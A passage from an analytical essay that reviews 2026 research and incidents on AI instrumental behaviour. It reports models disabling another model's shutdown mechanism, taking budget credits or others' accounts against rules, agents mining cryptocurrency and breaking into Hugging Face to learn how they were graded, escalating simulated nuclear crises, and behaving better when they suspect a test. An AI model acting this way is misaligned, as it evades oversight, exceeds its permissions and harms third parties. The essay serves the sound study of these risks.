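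Later work with more ordinary prompts found much less scheming and sabotage for self-preservation. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests by Google DeepMind researchers, this behavior dropped to almost nothing once they removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal from the prompts. The researchers said businesses almost never use such language.

Researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz left that language out too, yet they found models protecting *other* models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model after a history of friendly exchanges with it. In another Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that models might be imitating human concern for others or might have a broad aversion to harming other agents. If so, some protective behaviour has little to do with the task, and it would be wrong to assume that such behaviour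 is always instrumental.

### Taking money and computing power

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most informative test of resource-seeking. It tested ten models on seven office-like jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or submitting a computing job before a deadline. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget job, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the computing job, it was to use somebody else's account, which had a larger allowance. In other jobs, the models could interfere with a shutdown or a maintenance limit.

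The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it in 168 runs each, but a model that takes it 1 per cent of the time would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of never doing so in that many runs.

The researchers ran every job in eight versions. The table gives the results for six of them, calculated from the differences the researchers report.

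| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route does not work | 37 | 17.6% |

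Eighteen of the 86 cases therefore broke no rule. But the pattern supports an instrumental explanation, because the models rarely took the shortcut when it was useless and took it most often when nothing else would work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three AI models review the transcripts. In 83 of the 86 cases, the review supported the interpretation that the model took the shortcut to do its job, and in 78 of those the model had explicitly linked the two in writing. In 74 it had tried the official route first.

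Telling these models that success was critical made no difference, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Under the earlier cost-benefit model, an agent should accept a larger sacrifice to protect a more valuable core. When the official route failed, most runs also ended with the job unfinished and no shortcut taken, which a single-minded guardian would not have accepted.

The amounts were also modest. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the permitted savings. It took 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and stopped. Closing a budget gap is a goal that can be fully met, so even the model that broke the rule had no reason to take more than 500 credits.

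Clearer rules helped here too, though less than in the shutdown experiments. In a follow-up on the jobs where the Gemini models misbehaved most, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route failed. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that the job was stuck.

#### Does training by reward make it worse?

Reinforcement learning might make a model more inclined towards such means, because it rewards success. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested sixteen successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers rewarded it for answers that a program could verify. The 76 prompts covered topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and another AI judged whether each reply contained instrumental reasoning.

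The share rose from 25 per cent before reinforcement learning to a peak of 46 per cent early in it, then fell to 12 per cent in the finished model. Part of the rise came from an intermediate stage of training. The height of the peak is doubtful, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of replies there. The finished model's low share is more credible, because the judges agreed on 88 per cent of its replies. But its average score was 0.22, down from 0.30 before reinforcement learning, a smaller improvement than the shares suggest.

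This is evidence that rewarding success need not make a model talk more like a power-seeker. It is weaker evidence of how training would affect an agent with long projects, because extra money or computing power would be useful to that agent but not to a model solving a short maths problem. The prompts also tested only what the model wrote, not what it did.

#### Cases outside the tests

The clearest known case of an agent taking computing power unprompted involves a coding agent called ROME. Its developers, a team linked to Alibaba, reported that during training it diverted some of their graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. The task did not require this, so the case is a poor example of an agent protecting its task.

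*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The break-in was clearly linked to their task, since knowing the grading method would help an agent score well. These agents resemble the agent that fortifies its reward sensor, although they sought information about the score, not permanent control of it.

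Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that groups of these agents also worked together to acquire resources, in an essay marking a year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Resources" could mean many things, including passwords or processors, and the essay was written by campaigners, so this claim is not enough to establish a second case of agents seizing computing power.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators told the models they were in a simulation but connected them to the real internet by mistake. The models seem to have been doing a hacking exercise against the wrong targets, which is alarming for other reasons but isn't much evidence of a wish to expand. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case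 as serious.

### Acting before a threat arrives

The blackmail scenario comes close to preventive action, but the supervisor in it was about to act that afternoon. Anthropic's researchers noted that they had not tested whether a model would act against people who might become a threat later. That behaviour matters most for the home-planet argument, and the closest experiments have language models playing the leaders of hostile states.

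Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne found preventive reasoning in every game about a shift in power. Leaders of declining states argued for acting before things got worse, much as in Fearon's account of why such states attack. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and opponents backed down after a nuclear threat or strike only a quarter of the time.

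The models could describe the security dilemma well. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply, because backing down would encourage rivals elsewhere. The second game fits Herz's account of the dilemma better than Butterfield's, since Claude escalated despite understanding the spiral.

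In Carlsmith's example of an AI that fetches coffee, a deadline discourages a takeover because a takeover would take too long. Deadlines had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2 in Payne's games. Without a time limit, it was cautious and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A leader in these games could win in one move, so GPT-5.2 could still win by escalating on the last turn, and defeat after that turn would be final.

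These leaders were not security seekers, because each game had a winner, territory decided much of the outcome, and caution often led to defeat. Payne also grants that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. And models trained on decades of writing about nuclear strategy may be reproducing how leaders in that writing are supposed to think. I would not use the absence of concessions to predict how an AI would guard something it cared about.

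Whether defensive instructions reduce escalation remains an open question. Payne varied the scenario, the opponent and the time limit, but did not compare leaders told only to keep their country safe with leaders told to gain ground. As Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues had found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found in the same year that models were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Describing some of the simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to Lamparth's results. This suggests that describing a peaceful character may not calm a model, but those models are now several generations old, and a personality is different from an order to defend.

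### Restraint in models that could not succeed

Most of the models in the office jobs behaved well, as did most of those given clear shutdown instructions. How reassuring this is depends on why they behaved well.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It first claims that they probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report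 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact it or stop its publication, but did neither. If anything, METR's unflattering conclusion is more believable because METR reached it under those terms.

If METR is right, these models are more like Switzerland, which could not have conquered its neighbours, than like Lawrence, who could have marched into Afghanistan but chose not to. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting away with something has good reason to hold back, regardless of its goals. The same model might act if it had an even chance, and good behaviour at the lower odds, however consistent, would not settle whether it would.

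Better tests may not settle the question either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there is no agreed way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the existing measures. Claude Opus 4 was far less likely to blackmail anyone when it thought it was in a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a model clearly remarked that it might be in a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.
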